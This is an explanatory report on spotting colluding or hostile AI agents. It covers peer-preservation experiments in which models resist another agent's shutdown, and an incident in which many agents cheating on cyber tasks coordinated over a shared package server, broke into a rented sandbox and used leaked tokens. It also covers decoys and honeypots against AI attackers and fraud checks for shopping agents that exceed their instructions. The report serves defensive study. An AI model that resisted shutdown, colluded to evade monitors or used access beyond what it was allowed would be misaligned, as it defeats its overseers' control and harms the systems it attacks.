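In 2026, Potter and colleagues gave models a chance to resist the shutdown of another agent. The models sometimes resisted, and did so more often when they had worked well with that agent before. *Peer preservation in LLMs* repeated the core experiments with five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found both effects again.

The replication also replaced the threatened agent with a human employee who might be fired. The models' behaviour did not differ significantly between the two cases, so the results don't support the idea that models side with other AIs against people. They look more like loyalty to whoever the model has been working with, a familiar problem among human auditors. In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally protected their peers less, though the decline was not steady.

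A model that would resist a shutdown might not cover up a theft. Still, the effect of a shared history suggests an easy precaution. An operator can give a reviewing agent no memory of earlier work with the agent it reviews, or use a different reviewer each time. Employers rotate auditors for the same reason, but they can't erase an auditor's memory of the people they have worked with.

### What cooperation cost the agents

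The agents avoided most of what makes conspiracy risky for people, but they were not well organised. A group of 1,200 has about 719,000 possible pairs, and every agent could post to the same board. By 9 July, a list of the board's top-level entries was already 14 megabytes long. An agent that coordinated much of the work complained that there were "too many duplicate efforts".

Agents invented rules to avoid interfering with each other's work. They could claim ownership of a shared file, place a hold on changes or veto a plan. In one case the rules worked fairly well. When the owner of a shared file stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown and waited for objections before replacing the file. In another case, an agent proposed something risky, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when nobody did. In a third, an agent found that someone had overwritten its work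 despite a hold, and rushed to undo the change before the wrong program ran.

The agents also had problems with trust, though different ones from those that worry human conspirators. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Since anyone could post under any name, the agents began adding digital signatures to important messages. At least 19 of them published keys, and they signed 429 messages by the end of that day. One agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

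Some mistakes ended runs, as when one agent volunteered to test whether it could force its own environment to restart and never posted again. Within about ten minutes, other agents were posting warnings on the board not to repeat the test. Wijk and colleagues still judge that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. They are less certain how much the coordination helped overall, because the agents had found no general way past the scorer by 13 July.

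These problems waste the agents' effort, whereas the problems of human conspiracies lead to exposure. Duplicating an experiment, for example, doesn't prompt anyone to report the others. The exception is volume, which exposed the agents when the package server failed on 4 July.

### Traces of coordination

People can conspire in person without leaving a record, but AI agents have to write information somewhere to exchange it, and on a company's network that location is usually logged.

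The shared storage at OpenAI was full of evidence. The part of the package server that held the main board contained about 20 million files and directories when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. Roughly 1.2 million had names starting with "zz", which agents used to put their messages at the top of a list. Nearly all of the other 18.8 million seemed to come from agents cheating on cyber tasks too. From a first inspection, Wijk and colleagues thought that fewer than 5% of those looked like ordinary use of the server, so almost any entry a responder opened at random would have been worth investigating.

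A monitor can find such messages without understanding them. On a package server, many agents should read packages and few should create them. If hundreds of supposedly separate agents both write entries and read each other's, the server is functioning as a message board, whatever the entries contain. Monitors therefore need logs of reading as well as writing. Blocking this board would not have stopped all communication, because agents also passed information through an outside service and Hugging Face datasets. But OpenAI estimates that at least 95% of the forbidden messages on the package server went through the main board.

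Agents that work together also leave a trace when they contact the same destination. The agents sent much of their traffic through a hacked sandbox that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. One test run contacting an unfamiliar sandbox might mean little, but dozens of runs with different tasks contacting the same one need a common explanation. A monitor can look for these shared destinations, much as banks look for accounts that share a telephone number.

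Timing gives similar evidence. On 11 July, after one agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. About 100 joined in a single hour. Suppose that 500 unrelated runs each have a 1% chance of turning to a particular outside company in a given hour. About 5 would do so on average, with a standard deviation of

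√(500 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 2.2

so 100 would be more than 40 standard deviations above the average. But honest copies are not unrelated either, since a software update can send all of them to the same site at once. Synchronised activity therefore needs a much higher threshold for agents than for people, and it is better evidence if the agents had different tasks and started at different times.

The order of events can help distinguish the two explanations. If agents change course shortly after reading the same entry in shared storage, and similar agents that haven't read it do not, the entry probably caused the change. The investigators reconstructed the attack roughly this way, by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, but they had copies of most of the messages and several days to analyse them. A monitor working during an attack would have far less time, though it might not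 need to identify every participant. One coordinating agent sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Stopping a few such agents early might disrupt a large group, but others could take over, as happened when the board's founder handed its notes to a successor with a bigger budget.

Agents can coordinate in some ways without exchanging messages. Two agents independently invented personal mailboxes on the board within about five hours of each other. Agents also understood short, cryptic messages that seemed to lack essential context, perhaps because the writer and the reader were copies of the same model. Instances that think this much alike could divide up work, or all avoid the same monitored server, without communicating. This would look suspicious if two human strangers did it repeatedly, but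 copies of a model may do it in honest work, so a monitor has little evidence of wrongdoing except the harm that results.

### Dividing duties among agents

Giving invoice approval to one agent and payment to another adds little protection if both are instances of the same model with the same information. In the earlier formula, r would be close to 100%, because whatever persuaded the first agent to accept a fraudulent invoice would probably persuade the second. The chance of failure would stay near 1 in 100 instead of falling to 1 in 10,000.

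A different model makes a better second approver, provided that it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If it approved 30% of the fraudulent payments that got past the first model, the overall risk would fall to 0.3%. Operators can measure the overall risk by planting false invoices and counting how often both models approve the same one. Multiplying the models' separate error rates would assume that their errors are independent, which is what the test is meant to check. For large payments, a human approver differs most from the first model, but someone who approves hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them.

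The two agents also need to be unable to communicate outside the approval process. Cybersecurity Dive reports that OpenAI now plans more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of its agents' reasoning. Isolation makes explicit coordination harder, but copies of the same model can still make the same bad decision without communicating.

Separation of duties therefore works for agents only when the parties differ enough to disagree. Tips from colleagues lose most of their value when the colleagues are copies of the offender, at least until developers have trained agents to report each other, given them someone to report to, and tested whether they do it. Shared storage and common destinations remain strong signals of collusion, provided that alert thresholds account for how often honest copies do the same thing at the same time.

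## Decoys and planted credentials

Shared storage is hard to monitor because honest agents use it too. Defenders can avoid this problem by adding decoys to a network. No honest user needs them, so any contact with one can raise an alert. A honeypot is a fake system, such as a server that holds no real data. A honeytoken is a fake piece of data, often a password or an access key. A decoy can also be a planted file, such as a spreadsheet with a tempting name.

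### Why decoys give few false alarms

Most detectors have to learn what normal behaviour is, but the owner of a decoy already knows that normal contact is close to zero. An accountant, for example, has no reason to log in to a server she doesn't use for work.

This greatly reduces the base-rate problem. In the earlier example, 10 of a million sessions were hostile. If four of those touch a decoy, and only one honest session in a million does, investigators get four true alerts and about one false one. The earlier detector caught nine hostile sessions but raised about 1,000 false alarms. The decoy misses more intruders, but it raises so few alerts that investigators can take every one seriously.

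Honeywords apply the same idea to stolen password files. The system stores several false passwords next to the real one for each account. With 19 false passwords, a thief who tries one of the 20 at random has a 95% chance of giving himself away.

The rate of honest contact with a decoy is never quite zero. For example, a company's own inventory software may contact every address on the network, so the security team has to exempt it. Decoys can work against any intruder, human or not, that explores and can't tell the decoy from the real thing, as long as honest users leave the decoy alone.

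Deception can also work on an attacker's mind by wasting their time, raising doubts or exploiting biases. This kind depends on human traits, and most research on it has used human attackers.

### Experiments on human attackers

The Tularosa study is probably the largest controlled experiment of this kind. Its participants were 139 professional red-teamers, whom organisations hire to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Each spent a day attacking a separate copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. In two of the four conditions, the network also contained 50 decoys, which answered scans much as real machines did but could not be broken into. The researchers warned participants in two conditions, one with decoys and one without, that there might be deception on the network.

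Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed the results for 123 of the participants. The table's last column counts attempts to use EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows, against real machines.

| Condition | Participants | Successful exploits reported, average | EternalBlue attempts detected, average |
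|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

On both measures, people who faced decoys did significantly worse than people who didn't. The decoys also worked well as alarms, because every participant who faced them set one off before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. Of the commands that named a machine's address, 52% named a decoy, about what you would expect if people chose at random among 50 real machines and 50 decoys. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys.

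Participants who were warned about decoys touched their first one after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for the others. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned participants went looking for the deception. Fewer of them tried to log in to a decoy (11, compared with 22 without the warning). The researchers count this as lost progress, but the warning may also have kept some people from wasting effort. Warning people about decoys that didn't exist had no statistically significant effect, although some of them blamed their failures on deception.

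The participants had only a day and faced no risk of arrest. Criminals with more time and more to lose may be more careful.

According to *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025), the Tularosa work helped to motivate ReSCIND, a programme that looks for ways to impede attackers by exploiting their cognitive biases. ReSCIND is run by IARPA, the research arm of the US Director of National Intelligence. Washington Technology's *IARPA makes awards in 4-year effort studying hacker psychology* (2024) reported its launch in February 2024. IARPA's *ReSCIND Data Sets* lists more than a dozen studies, including one that tested at least 17 biases on 420 people, but it describes the participants and the data, not the findings.

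In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 61 skilled participants attack a simulated business network over two days. For some participants, the researchers planted "triggers" meant to set off particular biases. They gave some accounts names that falsely suggested administrator rights, to see whether attackers would trust the names without checking. They also planted a notes file that offered a quick but risky shortcut, meant to appeal to people who hate losing progress.

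Of the network's 38 machines, 13 lay on the route to the most valuable targets. The control group aimed 68% of its commands at those 13 machines, while the group facing triggers on the same network aimed only 50% at them. The triggers also seemed to make attackers noisier, since intrusion-detection software raised more alerts on one of the machines. The evidence that triggers reduced overall progress is weaker, because the p-value was 0.0495 and would not remain significant after correcting for even one additional comparison.

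A bigger problem is that the control group's network had no planted items, so the triggers may have worked simply because they were good decoys, regardless of the bias they were meant to exploit. A fairer test would give the control group equally tempting items that didn't appeal to a bias.

Charles River Analytics, a ReSCIND contractor, says it also manipulated attackers, most effectively through loss aversion and the habit of judging things by what they resemble. IARPA lists 34 participants in the study of each bias. These studies don't show whether AI agents have the same biases. Models could have picked some up from human writing, but an agent doesn't get frustrated after long hours of work as a person might.

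### Luring AI agents away from real targets

The first honeypots built for AI agents appeared in late 2024, according to Pasquini and colleagues. One was the LLM Agent Honeypot, which Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research put on the public internet. To tell agents from people, it hid instructions in its replies that a language model might follow, and it analysed the attackers' timing. Models have since become better at resisting planted instructions, and newer decoys rely more on ordinary-looking bait.

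In an early experiment, *Perry* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in two of ten trials on a network without decoys and in none of 30 trials with them. With only two successes, this is weak evidence that decoys prevent theft. But about 90% of the agent's commands went to decoys, so it had trouble telling them apart from real machines.

The 2026 experiments used stronger attackers. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a fake server that grows as the attacker explores it. When an agent opens a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model writes one to fit what the agent has already seen. Ordinary software then makes sure the file looks the same if the agent checks it again. Four models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3) attacked 15 web applications with known flaws. Each model had three attempts at each application, with up to 200 tool calls per attempt.

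In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) placed a fake page beside a real, vulnerable one. The fake page responded to an agent's probes with increasingly strong hints of a weakness. They tested eight publicly available attack agents, running each three times with each of two models from the Claude or DeepSeek families. The experiment covered one application with one flaw.

In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 read each application's source code before the attack and plan fixed decoys for that application. If a visitor touched a decoy, or sent an attack to a page the plan had marked as risky, a router sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. The attackers were Opus 4.8 itself and ARTEX running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. ARTEX is the ready-made framework that criminals have reused.

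*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) reports the smallest experiment and the most useful comparison. Ghifiardi gave a 4-billion-parameter model a records service that leaked its real access key, told the model where to look, and then replaced the leaked key with a fake one.

| Experiment | Attacker | Successful attacks without deception | Successful attacks with deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSnare | Four models, 15 applications | 29 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
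| AgentTrap | Eight agents, two models each | 46 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| Roh and colleagues | Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Roh and colleagues | ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 (31 valid runs) |
| Roh and colleagues | ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Ghifiardi | One small model | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

AgentSnare's result of zero successes is a little less impressive than it looks, because the model failed in 31 of the 60 pairings even without a defence. Zero successes in the other 29 is still compatible with a true success rate of about 10%. AgentTrap's effect came mostly from two of its eight agents, which accounted for six of the eight successes that disappeared.

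AgentTrap's fake page also asked agents for the key to their own model account, and they handed it over in 9 of 48 runs. Other agents refused, or ran their tools in an environment without access to the key. A site that leaves such a page publicly accessible might also collect keys from honest agents.

### Lures and tripwires

The results for fixed decoys seem to conflict. When AgentSnare planted 13 fixed items, such as misleading files and fake accounts, the attackers succeeded in 29 of 60 pairings, the same number as before. They ignored some items as irrelevant to their goals and dropped others after a check or two. In Ghifiardi's first test, a model bypassed every decoy and took a real leaked key in six requests. Yet Roh and colleagues' fixed decoys worked very well.

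The most likely explanation is that the decoys had different purposes. A lure works only while it holds the agent's attention, but a tripwire has to be touched only once. Roh and colleagues' router typically moved ARTEX to the copy after five or six requests, and on 26 of the 60 tasks ARTEX then broke into the copy. The decoys didn't make ARTEX's attacks less skilful, but they exposed it early enough for the router to move it.

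Even there, decoys explain only part of the result. In 28 of the 51 valid ARTEX runs, the router identified the attacker through an attack on a page marked as risky, not through a decoy. Roh and colleagues also didn't test having the router simply block the visitor.

In Ghifiardi's comparison without deception, simply removing the leaked key cut successful thefts from 20 of 20 to none. Replacing it with a fake key prevented just as many thefts and also exposed the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. An organisation should therefore fix the weakness first, then use decoys to expose attackers looking for it.

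Wasting an attacker's time also achieves less when the attacker is software. AgentSnare absorbed half of the agents' tool calls, but an operator can respond by raising an agent's budget or starting more copies, while a human red-teamer can't recover a lost half day. The fake evidence may do more lasting damage, because 648 of the agents' 724 attempts to report success relied on it. ARTEX reported planted secrets as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks, so its operator would have had to check every finding.

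Telling an agent to expect decoys doesn't seem to solve this. AgentSnare also tested Rouxii, an attack agent built to look out for honeypots. Rouxii sent 40% of its calls to the fake server, compared with 38% for an ordinary agent using the same model. It was more careful about what it reported, but 78% of its claims were still based on fake evidence. This roughly matches the Tularosa result, although Rouxii and the ordinary agent differed in more than the warning.

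### Honest agents that take the bait

Decoys depend on legitimate users leaving them alone. A person with a working key would rarely look for another, but it isn't clear that agents will behave the same way. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but looked at a debugging page, found the planted key there, used it instead and lost its access. In another test, a legitimate agent running on a different model saw the decoy and left it alone. Two cases with small models can't establish how often agents take the bait.

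Agents explore more than people because exploring takes them so little time and effort. A coding agent that needs one setting may search every file in a project, including a planted one. If honest agents touched decoys in 1% of sessions, the four true alerts in the earlier example would come with about 10,000 false ones, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 400,000 to 40.

After each run with decoys, Roh and colleagues sent a harmless crawler through the site, and the router never classed it as an attacker in 117 runs. This is some evidence that false alarms are rare, but the crawler only followed links. It didn't log in, search or upload anything, as a customer's shopping agent might. Also, 117 runs without a false alarm are still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 2.6%.

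One remedy is to weigh each kind of contact with a decoy differently. Listing a folder that contains a planted file is very weak evidence of hostility, opening the file is somewhat stronger, and using the password inside it is much stronger. In an invented example, 40% of hostile agents and 1% of honest ones open the file, and 20% of hostile agents and 0.01% of honest ones go on to use the password. Raising the alert only when an agent uses the password increases the ratio of the hostile alert rate to the honest one from 40 to 2,000, but it misses half of the hostile agents that an alert on opening the file would have caught.

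The decoy's location also matters. Ghifiardi concludes that a decoy has to be on the attacker's path, because agents skip decoys beside it. But the debugging page was on the honest agent's path too, so a better place is somewhere only an agent seeking wider access would go. For an agent that processes invoices, the decoy might be a fake key to the payroll database. A general-purpose coding agent has few places outside its normal path, since almost any file could be relevant to its work.

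Operators can also tell their agents to use only the credentials they were given. An agent that then uses a planted key has broken a rule, whatever its reasons. Operators should not give agents a list of decoys to avoid, because a misaligned agent would read it too.

Since some alerts will be false, the response should be easy to undo. Ghifiardi's system cut off a client for 15 minutes. Roh and colleagues' router never moves a visitor back from the decoy, so a misclassified customer would keep placing orders with a fake shop.

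Decoys can also miss hostile agents, because models sometimes recognise artificial situations. An untouched decoy is therefore only weak evidence that no hostile agent is present. Large numbers of agents may help the defender, because only one has to touch a decoy. But copies of one model may all avoid the same decoy, and an instance that finds one can warn the others if they share a message board.

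OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems after the July attack. Its agents had already used credentials they found online, so they might well have tried a fake one on OpenAI's package server. On 13 May, almost two months before the break-in, an agent that was missing a file used a Hugging Face token that somebody had exposed on the internet. On 26 May, agents found six more such tokens and used them to create a repository. OpenAI hasn't said where it will put the tripwires or how often honest runs set them off. In a hacking test, the tripwires would have to sit outside the exercise, since finding credentials may be part of the task.

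No decoy will catch an agent that does harm while staying within its assigned task. When intruders have to explore the network, decoys can expose agents as they do people, as long as most of the network's honest users are people. Where honest agents explore the same systems, decoy alerts need new thresholds based on what an agent does with a decoy and how often honest agents do the same.

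## Fraud analytics when customers also use agents

Some customers now use AI agents to shop for them, so online shops and banks have to deal with honest agents as well as malicious ones. Fraud systems for card payments developed when nearly every honest customer was a person, so any software at the checkout was suspicious.

### One card payment, check by check

Suppose a customer buys a $180 coat online. The shop or its payment company collects evidence about the purchase, and the bank that issued the card adds its own. Checks vary by company, but the table shows some common ones and what each typically finds.

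| Check | Cardholder | Thief with a stolen card | Cardholder's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device and location | Familiar phone, home city | Unfamiliar computer | Browser in a data centre |
| Purchase velocity | One or two purchases in an hour | Many purchases in a hurry | Perhaps several shops in a minute |
| Typing and mouse | Irregular, with pauses | Often a script | Pasted text, pointer that jumps |
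| Links to known accounts | Usual delivery address | Address or device from an earlier fraud | Usual address, but a device that looks like thousands of others |

Velocity is the number of payments within a set time that share something, such as a card number. A velocity rule raises an alert when this number passes a limit, for example four purchases on one card in ten minutes or three cards on one device in an hour. Counting by card catches a thief who spends quickly before the owner cancels the card, while counting by device catches someone testing a list of stolen card numbers.

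Behavioural biometrics measure how a visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. A bank can compare these measurements with the customer's own habits, as it does with an account profile, or just check whether they look human.

The system then combines the checks into a score. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 payments is fraudulent. A data-centre location multiplies the odds of fraud by 8, a burst of purchases by 5 and machine-speed typing by 20. Delivery to the cardholder's home multiplies them by 0.1, because thieves rarely send goods there. For an honest agent with all four traces, the odds of fraud are

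(1 ÷ 999) × 8 × 5 × 20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.08

or a probability of about 7%. A bank that approves payments below 5%, refuses them above 50% and challenges the rest would challenge this one, perhaps by sending a code to the customer's phone. If that happens often, there is little point in sending an agent.

The score is also too high, because the location, the burst and the typing aren't independent evidence when software is doing the shopping.

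### Why automation counted as a warning sign

Forestell (2025) writes in *From bot to buyer*, an article for the card network Visa, that merchants have spent decades tuning their systems to detect activity that doesn't look human. This made sense because criminals use bots to try stolen passwords and guess card numbers on a large scale, and honest shoppers rarely had any reason to automate a purchase. Visa recorded a 25% rise in malicious transactions started by bots over six months, and a 40% rise in the United States.

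Now that they do, the signal weakens quickly. Let h be the share of fraudulent payments that look automated, f the share of honest people's payments that do, and a the share of honest payments that agents make. The likelihood ratio is

h ÷ [f + a × (1 − f)]

If h is 40% and f is 0.5%, the ratio is 80 when no honest customer uses an agent. It drops to 40 when agents make 0.5% of honest payments, to about 5 at 7%, and to 1 at 40%. Above 40%, automation is evidence that a payment is honest. The ratio halves when a roughly equals f, so the signals with the fewest false alarms weaken first.

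Honest agents can also break velocity rules, which limit things like purchases per card or cards per device over a short period. An agent may split a shopping list among six shops and pay them all within a minute, which breaks a limit on purchases per card. Limits on cards per device can flag honest customers even if each buys only one thing. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, recorded the browser fingerprints (details such as screen size, fonts and number of processor cores) of people and of seven agents that operate a web browser. The 56 students used their own computers and produced 57 different fingerprints. Manus, an agent that runs in its provider's cloud, produced the same fingerprint in 97% of its runs. A shop that counts cards by fingerprint could therefore mistake a hundred honest Manus customers for one thief using all their cards.

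Other payment arrangements can hide repeat purchases from the shop. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that the payment company Stripe completes agents' purchases with a one-time virtual card. If every purchase has a new card number, a shop that counts purchases by card number will never count more than one per card. The company that issues the virtual cards can still group the purchases by the account that pays for them, but the shop may not be able to.

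### Recognising agents from the way they browse

A shop that wants to treat agents differently first has to recognise them. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, each agent made 1,000 runs across three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. People moved the mouse in continuous paths, but the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. Two of the agents, Manus and Skyvern, averaged 1.4 and 9.5 milliseconds between keystrokes. ChatGPT Agent pasted text with the Windows shortcut even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac.

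The AI agent Skyvern repeatedly typed some text, deleted it and typed a reworded version, so a rule that treats corrections as a sign of a human customer would sometimes be wrong. Overlapping keystrokes may be a better sign, since people often press the next key before releasing the previous one.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) added network traces, such as the encryption options that a browser offers when it connects. The study compared six agents, each run 30 times, with 30 people and three web crawlers, which are programs that follow links to collect pages. The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had almost identical network traces but used the mouse and keyboard differently. People were harder to recognise from timing alone than any of the agents or crawlers. The people all used the researchers' own laptop, so their network traces describe one machine.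 But behaviour alone gave perfect results, so the main finding doesn't depend on that laptop.

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, studied the harder problem of whether a website can identify the model running an agent. They had 14 models search Wikipedia and shop on Amazon using the same harness. A script on each page recorded clicks, scrolls, key presses and the pauses between them. The pauses were the most informative feature, because models differ in how long they wait before acting and how much the wait varies.

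*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) included scripted bots that posed as people or as AI agents. All four of its classifiers recognised all 24 human visits, but with so few visits, the true error rate for people could still be as high as 12%. The classifiers' only mistakes were confusing bots with agents. Two of them labelled about 13% of the 360 bot visits as AI agents, which would matter to a shop that admits agents but refuses bots.

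The table uses F1, which combines the share of a classifier's identifications that are right with the share of actual cases it finds. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Experiment | Classes | Result on familiar conditions | Result on something new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 7 agents and people | F1 above 0.99 | F1 of 0.63–0.80 from behaviour on an unseen task, 0.93–0.97 with browser fingerprints added |
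| Kang and colleagues | 6 agents and people | 100% accuracy | Not tested on new agents or versions |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 14 models | Average F1 of about 0.75, with a best score of 0.96 for one model | Near chance in a new harness |

These systems are much weaker when a new model appears. Lugoloobi and colleagues also left each model out of the training data in turn and tested whether the classifier could flag it as unfamiliar. The AUC was above 0.60 for most models, where guessing gives 0.50. It reached 0.84 for GPT-5.4 but fell to 0.38 for Seed-2.0-Lite on one shopping task, although Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when the training data included it. A shop can therefore be quite confident that a new model is one it has seen before.

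Adding random delays between actions sharply reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on traces without delays. Retraining it on delayed traces restored most of its accuracy, because the retrained classifier relied more on what the agent clicked and which keys it used. Whichever side adapted last had the advantage, and a website with labelled examples can retrain its classifier in seconds.

A checkout leaves little time for detection. In Wang and colleagues' test, accuracy from behaviour alone kept improving for about three minutes, but most agents had finished the task by then. Adding browser fingerprints cut the time to about one minute. Existing tools did worse. The free bot controls from Cloudflare, a website security company, fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself.

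Recognising an agent doesn't show whether it works for a thief or an honest customer. Fingerprinting can even help criminals, because a hostile shop that recognises the model can choose hidden instructions known to work on it. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn about such attacks, which would subvert an honest customer's agent.

### Who authorised the agent, and for what?

Card networks are trying to make honest agents identify themselves. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports that Mastercard's system registers and authenticates agents before any transaction. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the agent shows the merchant who it is, which consumer it represents and whether it can pay. To show that it can pay, the agent presents a token in place of the card number, so it doesn't need to hold the number.

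*Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) describes a virtual card for agents that Mastercard introduced in September 2026. Cardholders can cap the agent's spending, require their own approval before checkout or limit the agent to certain retailers. A record called Verifiable Intent shows who authorised the agent and what it was allowed to buy.

These controls change what the bank has to check. Suppose a customer authorises an agent to buy running shoes for up to $120 at either of two shops by Friday. The bank could approve a payment only if

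valid signature AND amount ≤ $120 AND permitted shop AND before Friday AND item is running shoes

None of these conditions depends on typing speed or on whether the buyer is human. Suppose a malicious product page gets the agent to buy a $95 gift card at one of the two shops. The payment fails only the last condition, which the bank usually can't check because an ordinary card payment includes the shop and the amount but not the items. Visa therefore lists structured shopping-cart data among the things agent payments still need, along with signed statements of intent and rules on liability.

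Mastercard also warns that credentials can be valid "but still misaligned with intent". The gift card example is easy to judge because the customer asked for something specific. If she had asked the agent for a nice birthday present, the gift card might have been what she wanted. Liability is also unclear. When Fortune asked who would be responsible for a purchase outside the cardholder's instructions, Mastercard referred to the Verifiable Intent record and did not say who would pay.

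A missing signature is also weak evidence of fraud until most honest agents sign their requests. Wang and colleagues list four agents that don't take part in Web Bot Auth, a voluntary scheme for signing web requests. Suppose that 95% of thieves' agents are unsigned. If 10% of honest agents sign, a missing signature is about 1.1 times as likely from a thief's agent as from an honest one (0.95 ÷ 0.90). If 90% sign, it is 9.5 times as likely (0.95 ÷ 0.10). By the time most honest agents sign, however, thieves will have more reason to register agents of their own. The bank still has to check that the person who gives an agent a card owns the card.

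### How common agent purchases are

Most published figures are about attitudes. Sataua cites a survey for the payments company ACI Worldwide in which 7% of US and UK fashion shoppers would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions set in advance, and more than half were uncomfortable with AI buying for them at all. Automated traces may still be more common than these answers suggest, because some agents fill in the checkout page and leave only the final click to the customer.

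Counts of actual payments also depend on what they exclude, and raw totals are higher than filtered ones. Visa's *Agentic Payments*, which uses public blockchain data up to April 2026, excludes test payments and wash activity, in which the same party is on both sides of a trade.

Evidence on losses is weaker still. Mastercard cites research in which 78% of financial institutions expected agent purchases to increase fraud significantly, but that figure measures expectations, not losses. Visa's 25% increase covers malicious bots in general and doesn't show how much money was lost.

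Some banks have acted without waiting for better figures. Revell (2026), in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*, reports that a group of global banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security. Abdullahi (2026), in *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns*, reports that major US banks were restricting agents' access to customer accounts by October. PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan Chase blocks agents that shop with a customer's card number, while agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup.

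Agents may do more than customers ask, which is one reason for caution. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) relays an Axios report that some agents had apparently gone beyond customers' instructions. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. A general block would stop such agents if the bank recognised them, but it might also push customers towards agents that pass as people.

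### Fraud rings and scarce resources

Another approach is to examine what customers share with each other instead of how they behave. A fraud ring runs many accounts, and each may look harmless by itself. Analysts draw a graph in which each account is a point, and they link accounts that share an address, device, telephone number or bank account. Suppose accounts A and B share a device, B and C share a delivery address, and C and D send money to the same bank account. Once the bank confirms that A is fraudulent, it can follow the links to D, even though A and D share none of these details directly.

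The method works because people reuse things that are inconvenient to replace. Bolton and Hand describe telephone fraudsters who often called the same numbers from another account after the company cut them off.

Agents weaken some links between customers and create other, misleading ones. In a graph of a million customers, a browser fingerprint shared by 50,000 users of one agent product would join them all into one apparent fraud ring. Analysts can reduce the problem by giving rare links more weight, just as peer comparison gives small groups more weight. The same formula gives the fingerprint a weight of ln(1,000,000 ÷ 50,000) = ln(20), or about 3, and a bank account shared by 20 customers a weight of ln(1,000,000 ÷ 20) = ln(50,000), or about 11.

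The more lasting question is which of these things an agent can't easily make more of. The table gives a judgement on each.

| Shared item | What a ring with agents needs for another one | Scarcity |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | A few automated steps | Very low |
| Browser fingerprint | Different settings, some of which Skyvern already overrides | Very low |
| Network address | A rented connection | Low |
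| Telephone number | A small payment and sometimes an identity check | Moderate |
| Delivery address | A place where somebody can collect the goods | High |
| Payout bank account | Somebody who can pass the bank's identity checks | High |

A payout account is the account that receives the proceeds. In an invented example, a ring earns $150 from each fake customer account before the bank closes it, and a new payout account costs $450. With 200 fake customers, giving each one its own payout account would cost $90,000 and bring in $30,000. To make a profit, the ring has to use each payout account for more than

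$450 ÷ $150 = 3

fake customers. Even a ring with unlimited agents would leave groups of at least four in the graph. That isn't conclusive, because a family of four may also share a bank account. But few families open all their accounts in the same week and buy the same phone.

Delivery addresses are less useful for gift cards and other digital goods, which don't need to be shipped. Cryptocurrency also reduces the need for a payout account because software can create new wallets at almost no cost, but a thief may still face an identity check when converting the money into cash. Rings can also pay people to receive parcels or money. An agent can easily find and write to such people, but each of them can talk to the police, as human accomplices always could.

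All of this assumes that the agent is trying to get money or goods. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to get information, which an agent can collect without a bank account or an address.

### Benford's law and invented numbers

Some frauds involve no purchase at all, only false entries in the accounts. Auditors sometimes test for these by looking at the first digits of the amounts. Benford's law predicts that the share of numbers beginning with digit d is

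P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

which gives 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. Growth at a steady percentage shows why. An amount that grows by 10% a year takes more than seven years to get from $100 to $200, but only about one year to get from $900 to $1,000. It therefore spends far more time with 1 as its first digit.

Many real datasets fit Benford's law well. *Benford's Law and First Letter of Word* (2017) compares the law with the populations of US counties in 2013 and finds a mean squared error of 0.0000285, or a typical difference of about half a percentage point per digit.

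Suppose a dishonest bookkeeper invents a ledger of 100 payments, ranging from a few dollars to tens of thousands, and tries to use every first digit about equally often.

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
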